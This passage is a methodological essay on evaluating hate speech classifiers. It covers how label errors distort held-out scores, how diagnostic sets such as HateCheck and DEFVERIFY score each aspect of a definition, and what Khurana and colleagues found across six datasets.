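Developers usually create a held-out set by splitting one labelled collection at random. Isaksen and Gambäck, for example, trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the other 20%, with the same class proportions in both. After a random split, the labels in both parts reflect the same annotator habits. Davidson's annotators tended to treat sexist terms as merely offensive, so a model trained on their labels learns to do the same and is marked correct for it on the test set. Collecting more data from the same annotators doesn't help, because they would label it with the same habits.

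Duplicates can also raise the score if one copy of a post is in the training data and another is in the test data, because a model can label the second copy correctly by memorizing the first one's label. An earlier team reported near-perfect results on data that came partly from Davidson's tweets. Isaksen and Gambäck found that 74% of that team's test data consisted of duplicates or of posts that were also in the training data.

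To detect an error shared by the training and test labels, an evaluator needs test labels from a different process. Balagopalan and colleagues trained some models on labels derived from the feature questions and others on direct judgements of the rule, then tested both on held-out items with direct judgements. The models trained on feature questions were less accurate and flagged too many items. If the test labels had also come from the feature questions, the test would have counted much of this over-flagging as correct. For comments, training a small language model on direct judgements instead raised its accuracy by 5.54%, while switching to a larger model raised accuracy by 2.12%. Results for comments varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

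### Combining the two rates of disagreement

If there are only two labels and the definition settles every post, simple arithmetic links accuracy to definition agreement. Let

- *e* be the share of posts on which the classifier disagrees with the dataset's labels, which is 100% minus accuracy
- *d* be the share on which the labels disagree with the definition
- *b* be the share on which both disagreements occur.

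On a post where both occur, the label is wrong and the classifier has given the other one, which must be right. The classifier therefore departs from the definition only where exactly one of the disagreements occurs. On a share *e* − *b* of posts, the label is right and the classifier differs from it. On a share *d* − *b*, the label is wrong and the classifier repeats it. In total:

mismatch with the definition = (*e* − *b*) + (*d* − *b*) = *e* + *d* − 2*b*

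Definition agreement is 100% minus this mismatch. The overlap *b* cannot exceed the smaller of *e* and *d*. Suppose accuracy is 90%, so *e* is 10%, and an audit finds that 12% of the labels are wrong, so *d* is 12%.

| Overlap *b* | Mismatch | Definition agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 78% |
| 1.2%, as expected if the errors are independent | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| 10%, the maximum | 2% | 98% |

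Knowing both rates therefore leaves a range of 20 percentage points. To narrow it, the auditor has to record which labels are wrong, not just how many, and check the classifier's output on those posts.

Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee higher definition agreement. If the same 12% of labels are wrong, a classifier with perfect accuracy would repeat all of those errors, so its definition agreement would be 88%. The classifier in the last row of the table has an accuracy of 90% but a higher definition agreement.

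The formula is exact only for two labels, where a classifier that disagrees with a wrong label must be right. With three labels, the classifier can still be wrong. For example, the definition might require "hate speech" when the dataset's label is "neither" and the classifier outputs "offensive".

### Rare aspects in an average

Suppose now that every label is correct. In a test set of 1,000 posts, 60 depend on one aspect of the definition, such as whether stereotypes count. The classifier is right on 95% of the other 940 posts and 20% of these 60, so it gets 893 + 12 = 905 posts right, an overall accuracy of 90.5%. Overall accuracy weights each kind of post by how common it is, so an aspect that decides 6% of posts can lower the total by at most six percentage points, even if the classifier gets all of them wrong.

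Isaksen and Gambäck's results show the same effect for a whole class. They trained several versions of BERT, a pretrained language model, on the Davidson dataset. The best one had a micro F1 of 0.913 but found only 36.4% of the tweets labelled as hate speech. Micro F1 pools all decisions before computing the score, and it equals accuracy when every post has exactly one label.

Comparing models by overall score can be just as misleading. Two of the BERT versions had almost the same micro F1, 0.910 and 0.909, but one found 34.3% of the hate speech and the other 21.3%. Isaksen and Gambäck also describe an earlier model that beat the 2017 baseline on overall F1 because it did better on the two larger classes, even though it did worse on hate speech.

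A classifier that never flags anything can have high accuracy, but its macro F1 will be low because macro F1 gives each class equal weight. It does not give equal weight to each aspect of the definition within a class. Suppose a test set has 60 hateful posts and 940 others, and six of the hateful posts insult a group that the classifier never recognises as a target. If it classifies everything else correctly, its macro F1 is 97.2%, even though it misses every post that tests this aspect.

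Macro F1 depends on the same labels as accuracy, so if the annotators had wrongly labelled those six insults as not hateful, the same classifier would have a perfect macro F1. Overall definition agreement would be 99.4%, still too high to make the problem obvious. An evaluator therefore has to measure definition agreement separately for each aspect, which a diagnostic set such as HateCheck makes possible.

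### When label errors are random

Wrong labels don't always produce a wrong classifier. Suppose annotators mislabel 12% of posts by accident, at the same rate for every kind of post. Most labels for each kind are still correct, and a model that learns general patterns instead of memorising single posts will tend to follow the majority. In the ideal case, it classifies every post correctly by the definition and disagrees with the test labels exactly where they are wrong. Then *e*, *d* and *b* are all 12%, the mismatch is zero, and the held-out score understates how well the model follows the definition.

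The result is very different if the same number of wrong labels all fall on one kind of post:

| Where the 12% of wrong labels fall | Accuracy | Definition agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly across all kinds of post | 88% | 100% |
| On every post of one kind, which makes up 12% of the data | 100% | 88% |

Both rows assume a model that perfectly learns the majority label for each kind of post. Real models don't learn these labels perfectly, but the comparison shows that a classifier that follows the definition can score lower on held-out data than one that doesn't.

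There is some evidence that a model's output can be right when the dataset's label is wrong. Isaksen and Gambäck reviewed a sample of BERT's errors on the Founta dataset and found several posts labelled hateful that did not seem clearly hateful to them. They relied on their own judgement and don't report the number of such posts.

Balagopalan and colleagues found that training on labels from the feature questions reduced their models' accuracy, on average, by as much as adding 20% to 40% random noise to the training labels. Yet the feature questions raised the average rate of violation judgements by less than 8 percentage points in two settings and by 15 to 20 in the others. This fits the idea that random label errors reduce accuracy less than consistent ones do. The comparison is rough, though, because a shift in the average judgement is not the same as the share of labels that changed.

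Real datasets probably contain both random and consistent labelling errors. Differences between the labels on copies of the same tweet in the Founta data could be largely accidental. But Davidson's annotators were consistently lenient towards sexist terms, so a model can't average that error out.

The ideal model learns the correct rule for each aspect of the definition if most of that aspect's labels are right. If annotators mislabel 40% of insults to a group at random, the model still learns the correct rule for all of them, but if they mislabel 60%, it learns the wrong one. Its accuracy on those posts, measured against the annotators' labels, is 60% in both cases.

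## Diagnostic test sets and relabelling by aspect

To measure definition agreement for one aspect, an evaluator needs posts whose correct label depends almost entirely on that aspect. Few real posts are like that, so researchers write their own. These posts form a diagnostic set, in which each group of posts isolates one phenomenon. *DEFVERIFY* adapted the diagnostic set from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020).

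### The 29 tests in HateCheck

The method comes from software engineering, where testers check a program's functions one at a time with inputs whose correct outputs they know. Röttger and colleagues listed 59 abilities that a hate speech classifier might need. They took these from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. Several interviewees said moderation systems flag people who repeat a hateful remark to condemn it. The team then kept only the abilities it could test with a single English text and an uncontroversial label. It left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

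Of the 29 remaining tests, 18 contain hateful posts, such as threats, slurs and insults phrased as questions. The other 11 contain posts that resemble hate speech but aren't hateful. The team wrote these posts as minimal contrasts to hateful ones, changing as little as possible. For instance, "I love [group]" differs from "I hate [group]" by one word. A classifier that relies mainly on the group's name will treat the two alike and get one wrong.

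Most of the posts come from 460 templates, such as "[group] are disgusting". The researchers filled the templates with names for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They wrote another 406 posts individually, for a total of 3,901. Ten trained annotators checked the labels, five per post. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of posts. The team removed the other 22, along with every post from the same templates so that no group would have fewer posts than the rest. That left 3,728 posts, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not.

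### Results in 2020 and 2026

Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models, one trained on the Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset, with all classes other than hate speech merged into one. They also tested two commercial classifiers, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. Every row of the table except the first gives the share of cases each classifier got right.

| | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
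| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macro F1 on held-out data | 70.8 | 70.3 | – | – |
| All hateful cases | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All non-hateful cases | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| All cases | 63.2% | 60.2% | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| Negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Neutral statements about a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
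| Harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |

A program that flagged every post would be right on 68.8% of the cases, more than either BERT model. The two models' held-out scores were almost identical, but one wrongly flagged about 79% of neutral statements about a group and the other about 41%. Some of the over-flagging may come from the training method, which gave extra weight to the rare hateful class.

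These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), Wang and Song ran four prompted language models on HateCheck. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. For the two BERT models it works out at about 56% and 57%. HateCheck has been public for years, so the newer models may have seen its cases in training. They also still make some of the older models' mistakes. For example, MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 posts that quote hate to condemn it.

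### When HateCheck's labels are wrong

HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. The protected characteristics include race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability and national or ethnic origin. Every label in the set follows this definition, so a classifier trained under a different one can score lower even when it applies its own definition correctly.

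Khurana and colleagues read the Waseem and Hovy definition as covering race, gender, religion and nationality, but not sexual orientation or disability. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), which also uses HateCheck, counts 373 hateful cases about gay people and 373 about disabled people. On Khurana and colleagues' reading, a model that follows the definition should leave all 746 unflagged, but HateCheck would count each one as a miss. HateCheck also has 81 non-hateful cases in which people use reclaimed slurs, and 34 of them contain a racial or sexist slur. Any use of such a slur meets the first Waseem and Hovy criterion, so on a literal reading the model should flag those 34, even though HateCheck labels them non-hateful.

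For other definitions, the correct label is unclear. HateCheck labels "Artists are parasites to our society" non-hateful because artists aren't a protected group. Davidson's definition mentions only "a targeted group", which could include artists.

The 2026 results show the same problem. All four models got the same 26 cases wrong, and in 24 of these someone abuses an individual or an unprotected target, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such posts non-hateful, but the models flagged them. Wang and Song interpret this as the models applying a broader definition than HateCheck's.

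Even HateCheck's definition leaves some room for interpretation. It lists national origin but not immigration status, although immigrants are one of the seven groups the test set covers. When Wang and Song put the definition in the prompt, one model, Hy4 Preview, missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had previously caught. Its stated reason was that immigrants weren't on the list.

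### The tags in DEFVERIFY

Khurana and colleagues replaced HateCheck's fixed labels with tags for the aspects each case shows, so an evaluator can derive the label that a given definition requires.

| Tag | Values | How it is applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target group | gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, nationality, disability | by the group mentioned |
| Dominance | yes or no | "yes" for men and white people |
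| Type of reference | group characteristic, stereotype, slur | a group's name counts as a characteristic |
| Incitement | hate, violence, discrimination | "violence" also covers implied violence; "discrimination" covers exclusion |
| Group insult | yes or no | "yes" if the post gives the group a negative attribute |
| In-group use | yes or no | "yes" only for reclaimed slurs |

Under these rules, "[group] are lazy" is a group insult but "I dislike [group]" is not, because it expresses only the speaker's feelings.

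HateCheck contained no attacks on dominant groups, so the team added cases about men and white people. Even if a definition excludes dominant groups, an evaluator needs these cases to check whether a model flags them by mistake.

Templates make it easy to add a group, but inserting a new group can change a sentence's meaning. "I'd never date [religious group]" suggests prejudice, while "I'd never date men" may only describe the speaker's sexual orientation. HateCheck's test for implicit derogation includes a harsher sentence of this type. Five annotators checked each original HateCheck case, but Khurana and colleagues report no comparable check of the added cases or the tags.

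Three of the six datasets have a class for posts that are offensive or abusive but not hate speech, such as "You are useless". HateCheck has no such class, so the team created one by moving in 165 non-hateful cases that contain swearing or abuse an individual, then adding 120 more. That makes 285, although one passage in *DEFVERIFY* gives the total as 265. If a dataset has only two classes, the correct output for these posts is "not hateful".

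Finally, the team removed the five spelling tests, which contain 760 cases. This left 2,968 of the original cases, 60.7% of them hateful under HateCheck's definition.

The tag for in-group use is the hardest to apply, because the text of a post often doesn't reveal who wrote it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used 300 posts containing slurs that some communities have reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, but they were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group. Written policies often don't settle whether in-group use is allowed, either. The hate speech policy of ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, and a reclaimed slur can be both. *DEFVERIFY* doesn't record whether a definition takes account of who is speaking, so its in-group tag identifies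 these cases but doesn't determine their label.

### From tags to a label

Khurana and colleagues describe the relabelling in words. One way to make it exact is to give each mark in a definition a number: 1 for included, 0 for excluded and ½ for unmentioned. If a post doesn't attack a group at all, it isn't hateful. For any other post:

value = min(target group, dominance, reference, consequence)

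The first number is the mark for the group attacked. The second is the mark for dominant groups, or 1 if the group isn't dominant. A post may refer to the group in several ways, and one included way is enough, so the third number is the highest mark among the references in the post. The fourth is the highest mark among its consequences, which are the three kinds of incitement and group insult. The formula takes the minimum because a post must meet all four conditions. A value of 1 means "hateful", 0 means "not hateful", and ½ means the definition doesn't determine the label.

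Consider three simplified definitions. All of them cover religion and gender.

| | Broad | Disadvantaged groups only | Incitement only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominant groups | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Reference by name | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference by stereotype | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group insult | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inciting discrimination | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule gives these labels for five sentences:

| Sentence | Tags | Broad | Disadvantaged groups only | Incitement only |
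| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "[Religious group] are useless." | religion, name, insult | hateful | hateful | not hateful |
| "Men are useless." | gender, dominant, name, insult | hateful | not hateful | not hateful |
| "Nobody should hire men." | gender, dominant, name, discrimination | hateful | not hateful | undecided |
| "Being late is typical of [religious group]." | religion, stereotype, insult | hateful | not hateful | not hateful |
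| "It's wrong to call [religious group] useless." | no attack | not hateful | not hateful | not hateful |

The incitement-only definition gives "Nobody should hire men" a value of min(1, ½, 1, 1) = ½, because it covers inciting discrimination but doesn't specify whether men can be a target. An evaluator should therefore leave the sentence out of the score. "Men are useless" gets min(1, ½, 1, 0) = 0. The definition excludes insults, so the sentence isn't hateful under this definition whether or not men can be a target.

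The rule treats the aspects as independent, which is too simple for some definitions. Under the definition that Khurana and colleagues derived from Dutch law, insults based on gender don't count but incitement against women does. To represent this, an evaluator needs a separate mark for each combination of target and consequence.

Aspects that a definition doesn't mention are harder to handle. Davidson's definition has a "?" for target groups and for every type of reference, so the rule would leave every attack undecided. Khurana and colleagues avoid this by setting expectations one aspect at a time. They expect the Davidson model to recognise incitement to violence even though Davidson's definition lists no groups. This is reasonable if "a targeted group" means any group, but then target groups should be marked "included" instead of "?". An evaluator has to decide whether each gap means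 "no restriction" or "not settled", and should record the choice before running the classifier.

### Scoring each aspect

To score one aspect, an evaluator computes the share of cases the classifier gets right among those that have the aspect's tag and a settled label. The evaluator should report under-inclusion as a share of the cases that are hateful under the definition, and over-inclusion as a share of those that are not. Khurana and colleagues similarly report separate accuracies for hateful and non-hateful cases where an aspect has both.

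SiftNinja's results show why both figures are necessary. It got 96.2% of the negated-hate cases right, far more than the other three classifiers, but mostly because it rarely flagged anything, and it missed 91% of all hateful cases.

An average over aspects can hide a failure just as an overall score can, so the evaluator should also report the worst aspect. Perspective was right on 76.6% of all cases but only 3.8% of negated hate. However, the lowest of many scores is partly due to bad luck. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 85% on each of ten aspects, and the evaluator tests each aspect with 30 independent cases. The classifier has about a 15% chance of scoring below 80% on any given aspect, and about an 81% chance of doing so on at least one. The evaluator should test the worst aspect again with new cases before concluding that it is a real weakness.

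### The 80% pass mark

Khurana and colleagues expect a model to do well on the aspects its definition covers, for example with at least 80% accuracy, because HateCheck's sentences are so simple. They don't derive this number from the consequences of errors. A platform might reasonably reject a classifier that misses one in five posts as plain as "I hate [group]".

The figure is also hard to verify with few cases. HateCheck's smallest test has 30. If a classifier gets 24 right, its score is exactly 80%, but its accuracy on all posts of that kind could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the plausible range for a proportion *p* observed in *n* cases:

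(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, 24 out of 30 gives a range of about 63% to 90%. The classifier would have to get at least 29 of the 30 right for the whole range to lie above 80%.

Even this interval is too narrow for cases built from templates, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent. A typical HateCheck test has 140 cases, but they come from about 20 templates, each filled with seven group names. If a template's wording causes a classifier to make an error, it may make the same error on all seven versions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that ignoring such clusters makes intervals too narrow. In the extreme case, the classifier gets either every version of a template right or every version wrong, so each template counts as one observation. If the 30 cases came from five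 templates, 24 out of 30 would then be equivalent to four out of five, and the Wilson interval would run from about 38% to 96%.

For less extreme cases, a common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per template and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If *m* is 7 and *r* is 0.5, the factor is 4, so 140 cases provide as much information as 35 independent ones.

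An evaluator can account for the clusters with a cluster bootstrap. This method draws whole templates at random with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. Wang and Song resample templates this way. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested AI agents on fifteen data-engineering tasks with five attempts each, and found that cluster bootstrap intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals such as Wilson's. The ratio could differ for hate speech templates.

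Resampling can't make up for having very few templates, though. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that methods based on the central limit theorem, including the usual correction for clusters, are unreliable on small test sets. If only five templates test an aspect, it is best to write more, since adding groups to the existing templates provides little new evidence.

### Correlated tags

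A low score on one tag may come from another tag that often occurs with it. GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the models that Wang and Song tested, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged cases about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only templates that exist for all seven groups, the excess for cases about Black people was 3.6 percentage points.

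The same method also showed that Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about the other six groups. Only the group name varied, so differences in wording can't explain the gap. A missing definition can't fully explain it either, because the gap was still 6.7 points after Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex, to the prompt.

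This comparison works well for target groups because the templates keep everything else fixed. To do the same for types of reference, an evaluator would need sets of sentences that make the same attack once through a name, once through a stereotype and once through a slur.

Khurana and colleagues reduce the overlap between tags by leaving some of them out. They tag a general stereotype only as a stereotype, even if the sentence names the group. They also tag calls for violence only as violence, although they recognise that these incite hate too. This keeps the scores for each aspect separate but can produce the wrong label. In the worked example, "Being late is typical of [religious group]" is not hateful under the second definition because its only reference tag is "stereotype". It would be hateful if it also had a tag for the group's name. Founta's definition covers inciting hate but doesn't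 mention violence. If "someone should beat up [group]" has only the violence tag, its label is undecided, even though it plainly incites hate.

One solution is to tag each case with every aspect that applies and mark one tag as the main one. The full set of tags determines the label, and the main tag determines which aspect's score the case counts towards.

### Implicit hate and more realistic sentences

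A high score on a HateCheck test shows only that the classifier lacks one particular weakness. Röttger and colleagues call this "negative predictive power" and advise against using the set in place of real held-out posts. A model that recognises "[group] are disgusting" may still miss the same contempt in a longer or subtler post. Only one of HateCheck's 18 tests for hateful content specifically covers implicit derogation. Khurana and colleagues deliberately chose simple sentences to check that models can recognise the most obvious hate speech, and acknowledge that real hate speech is often more complex.

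Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, objected that HateCheck's sentences are simplistic and that its templates don't reflect how prejudice varies by target, such as the association of immigrants with crime. To make the test cases more realistic, they had GPT-3.5 write new ones for the same seven groups and all 24 tests that don't concern spelling.

A second model then checked whether each case fitted its test. For negated hate, it first checked that the text contained a negation. A program then removed the negating words, and the model checked whether the remaining text was hateful. This filtering left 4,731 of the 5,874 cases.

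The new cases share fewer word sequences with each other than HateCheck's do. They also have lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, at 21.5 against 67.5 for HateCheck. Jin and colleagues interpret low perplexity as naturalness, but this is weak evidence because text written by one language model tends to have low perplexity under another, even if it doesn't resemble real posts.

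They tested the set on HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language. In 10 of the 13 tests of hateful content, it was less accurate on the new cases than on HateCheck's. Its high HateCheck scores had concealed a weakness. It had scored above 90% on most of HateCheck's tests for open hostility, insults and dehumanisation, but it missed many of the generated equivalents, which often contain no slur or swearing. One is a question about why a group thinks it deserves special rights.

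For non-hateful cases, by contrast, HateBERT did worse on HateCheck in seven of the 11 tests, partly because it flagged HateCheck's sentences more often in general. Jin and colleagues used a version of HateBERT trained on OffensEval, a dataset of offensive language, so some of its "errors" on swearing and personal insults may be correct under that dataset's definition. Relabelling is meant to solve this problem.

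Generated cases also have less reliable labels. Jin and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check the 795 unfiltered cases about trans people and 156 that target no protected group. Among those that passed the filter, the crowdworkers' label matched the intended one 92.7% of the time. An expert judged that 88.6% fitted the intended test. The crowdworkers judged that 78.6% did, but they barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.05).

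Some labels also depend on an aspect that the set doesn't record. One generated case in the test for unprotected groups calls for the eradication of heterosexuals and is labelled "non-hateful". HateCheck's definition protects sexual orientation without excluding dominant groups, so the label looks wrong under that definition.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. It keeps HateCheck's central definition, but local experts chose the protected groups for each country, guided by its legislation. People living with HIV, for example, are a protected group in the Philippine and Vietnamese tests but not in the Thai ones. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, reached F1 scores between 80.2% and 89.0% in the four languages. Across models, accuracy was lowest on posts that quote or mention hate to condemn it, and negated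 hate also remained difficult.

Ng and colleagues built one set from translated templates and another with a language model. Native speakers checked 16,415 of the template cases, and 13,579 passed. They checked only 400 of the 19,802 generated cases, and 72% of those passed. The generated cases scored lowest on whether they tested what they were supposed to test, with averages ranging from 0.47 out of 1 in Indonesian to 0.70 in Thai. This is a serious flaw for scoring by aspect, because if a case meant to test negation contains no negation, a classifier's mistake on it will still be counted as a failure to handle negation.

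## Results for six hate speech datasets

Khurana and colleagues trained classifiers on each of the six datasets and tested them on their relabelled version of HateCheck. They started from two pretrained language models: RoBERTa-base, a general model with 125 million parameters, and fBERT, a 110-million-parameter version of BERT adapted to offensive language. They trained each model on each dataset five times, with a different random seed each time, producing 60 classifiers. A seed fixes the random choices in training, so using several makes it less likely that the results reflect one unusually good or bad run.

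Each classifier used its dataset's original labels. For example, a classifier trained on the Davidson data labels each text "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither", and a hateful test case labeled "offensive" counts as a miss.

These are small models of an older type. Bunovska (2026) notes that researchers now also put the definition in a language model's prompt instead of training a classifier on a dataset. Khurana and colleagues excluded prompted models, partly because they considered learning from a prompt too poorly understood for a safety-critical task. They got similar results from their two models but don't claim that other types of model would do the same.

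### Held-out scores and diagnostic results

The table shows the macro F1 of each dataset's models on that dataset's held-out posts, and how the same models behaved on HateCheck. Khurana and colleagues chart the scores for each aspect, and the last two columns are based on their description of the charts.

| Training data | Held-out macro F1 | Aspects the definition includes | Groups expected to be excluded |
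| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamically Generated | 0.80–0.825 | good on most | right on men, wrong on white people |
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.80–0.825 | poor on race, gender and nationality, weak on the rest | right |
| Measuring Hate Speech | about 0.775 | good on violence, but misses much hate against all target groups | – |
| Davidson | 0.675–0.75 | good on violence, average on inciting hate and group insults | – |
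| Founta | 0.675–0.75 | average on inciting hate and group insults, with many false alarms | – |
| HateXplain | 0.675–0.75 | misses most hate | – |

The datasets in the first two rows have the same held-out macro F1, but only one produces models that follow most of its definition. A developer choosing between them by macro F1 would have no reason to prefer either. Differences in macro F1 further down the table mean little, because the datasets have two to four classes and tasks with more classes are usually harder.

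The range in the table excludes one run on the Dynamically Generated data because its macro F1 was only 0.35. A classifier that labels every post hateful would get the same score, since 54% of the posts are hateful and its F1 would be about 0.70 for the hateful class and zero for the other. The model probably learned nothing in that run.

**Waseem and Hovy.** This dataset has two hateful classes, so Khurana and colleagues had to assign each test case to one. They expected "sexist" for hate against women or trans people and "racist" for hate against Black people, Muslims or immigrants. The models mostly classified the cases about race as sexist, and the cases about gender and nationality as neither. The first error is much less serious in practice, because a platform that removes both racist and sexist posts would still remove "[racial group] are disgusting", mislabeled as sexist, but would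 miss the same sentence about women.

The models correctly did not flag attacks on men or white people, or attacks based on disability or sexual orientation. For men, this is weak evidence that the models learned the exclusion, since they also missed hate against women. The result for white people is stronger evidence, because the models flagged most of the cases about race.

**HateXplain.** Models trained on this dataset mostly failed to flag hateful cases, whether or not the dataset's definition mentions the aspect being tested. The definition specifies little beyond a list of target groups, so few of these misses clearly violate it. However, the models also missed hate against groups on the list, which includes women, Islam and gay people.

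**Measuring Hate Speech.** The models missed much of the hate against dominant groups, which the definition explicitly covers, and much of the hate against other groups. They did recognise incitement to violence. The definition may partly explain this pattern, because it describes a scale of severity and gives special attention to threats and dehumanisation. Khurana and colleagues expected the models to catch incitement to hate and discrimination as reliably as incitement to violence, but a reader who gives more weight to the severity scale might expect them to catch it less reliably.

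The Davidson models met expectations for violence but not for the other two aspects in their dataset's definition. The Founta models recognised hate based on gender, sexual orientation and religion, but they also flagged many harmless sentences about the same groups. A high hit rate on those groups therefore doesn't show that the models can distinguish attacks from mentions.

**Dynamically Generated.** The only clear failure is over-inclusion. The definition excludes men and white people as targets, and the models followed it for men but flagged statements about white people as hateful.

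### Removing the offensive class

A model trained on the Davidson, Founta or HateXplain data can detect that "[group] are disgusting" is an attack but still fail the test by labelling it offensive or abusive instead of hateful. To see how often this mattered, Khurana and colleagues removed the offensive or abusive class from the training data and retrained fBERT.

Accuracy rose for most aspects on all three datasets. The Davidson models improved most on the types of reference and now did well on attacks that name the group. Both the Davidson and Founta models improved on incitement to hate and group insults. The Founta models also improved on discrimination and stereotypes but still did poorly on slurs. The HateXplain models improved on target groups, dominant groups and every type of reference, but remained weak on discrimination.

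Removing a class also changes the balance of the remaining data, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the original models recognised the attacks and merely put them in the wrong class. Of the Davidson tweets, 1,430 are labelled hate speech and 4,163 neither, so removing the offensive tweets raises the hateful share from about 6% to about 26%. For HateXplain, the share rises from about 31% to 43%. For Founta, the team deliberately raised it from about a tenth to a third. A model trained on a larger share of hateful examples tends to flag more posts, which raises accuracy on hateful test cases even if the model has learned nothing new about the definition. Training a three-class model with the same share of hateful posts would separate the effect of removing a class from the effect of changing the balance.

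The two-class models were trained without offensive but non-hateful tweets, so they can't have learned Davidson's distinction between hate speech and merely offensive language from the dataset. Their higher score on hateful cases therefore isn't evidence that they follow the definition better.

### Offensive posts that aren't hate speech

Khurana and colleagues also tested the original models separately on the 285 items in the offensive class they had created.

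The Davidson models classified about half of these items as offensive and the Founta models about 60%, both lower than Khurana and colleagues had expected. The HateXplain models classified most of them as harmless. Models trained on the other three datasets, which have no offensive class, correctly classified most of them as not hateful.

The low figures for Davidson and Founta are hard to interpret because the correct label for many items is debatable. At least 100 of the items come from HateCheck's test of harmless swearing, in which people curse about things like forgotten keys. Khurana and colleagues assigned these to the offensive class after looking at definitions and sample posts. But Davidson's stated definition describes hate speech and doesn't specify how bad language must be to count as offensive, so "neither" is a defensible label for swearing aimed at nobody. Labeling these items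 as hate speech would violate the definition more clearly, and the models did so much less often.

### Testing each model on the other datasets

If definitions shaped what models learn, a model should recognise hate more easily in a dataset whose definition is similar to that of its training data. To test this, Khurana and colleagues tested each dataset's fBERT models on the other five datasets' test sets. The table gives the share of posts labelled hateful that each model recognised, averaged over the five seeds. Rows are the training data and columns are the test data.

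| | Davidson | Founta | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | Waseem and Hovy | Dynamically Generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | – | 11% | 35% | 53% | 2.8% | 26% |
| Founta | 47% | – | 36% | 60% | 11% | 41% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 54% | 11% | – | 52% | 4.5% | 20% |
| HateXplain | 23% | 3.2% | 25% | – | 0.5% | 20% |
| Waseem and Hovy | 49% | 22% | 40% | 16% | – | 6.9% |
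| Dynamically Generated | 90% | 68% | 75% | 95% | 67% | – |

Khurana and colleagues found that models did not tend to do better on datasets whose definitions were similar to that of their training dataset. The clearest example is the Waseem and Hovy dataset and the Dynamically Generated dataset, which have identical marks on all nine criteria. Models trained on either one got their lowest score on the other's test set. The Dynamically Generated models got their highest score on HateXplain, which matches their training dataset on only two of the nine criteria. The Davidson and Founta definitions have almost the same central sentence, yet the Davidson models recognised only 11% of Founta's hateful tweets.

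Test sets also differ in difficulty, which complicates this comparison. The Dynamically Generated models recognised 67% of the hate in the Waseem and Hovy data, while no other model recognised more than 11%. This was their largest lead over the next best model, at 56 percentage points compared with 35 to 46 on the other datasets. That fits the idea that a similar definition helps. But the effect doesn't appear in the opposite direction, since the Waseem and Hovy models recognised less of the hate in the Dynamically Generated data than any other models did. Thirty figures from six datasets can't rule out a small benefit from similar definitions, though they do show that other differences between datasets matter far more.

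The test also doesn't measure false alarms. A program that flagged everything would score 100% in every column, so some of the bottom row's advantage may come from flagging posts more readily. The failed training run could also have inflated that row. If it was one of the five fBERT runs and flagged every post, the other four averaged about 59% on Waseem and Hovy instead of 67%.

Finally, transfer depends on the labels of both datasets. If annotators departed from the two definitions in different ways, the predictions of a model trained on one dataset will differ from the labels of the other, however closely the definitions match.

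### Is the text type to blame?

All the models except those trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset did much worse on HateCheck than on their own held-out posts. Khurana and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models "learned the data, but not the intended aspects". The drop could instead come from a difference in writing style. HateCheck's mostly templated sentences are tidy and average about nine words, so a model trained on tweets full of hashtags, usernames and slang may fail on them regardless of its dataset's definition.

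Low definition agreement on these sentences means that the model often mislabels them under the definition, whatever the cause. The cause is disputed, and it affects how well the model can be expected to do on other text. If the sentences' unfamiliar style causes the errors, the same model might apply the definition well to the tweets that a platform wants to moderate.

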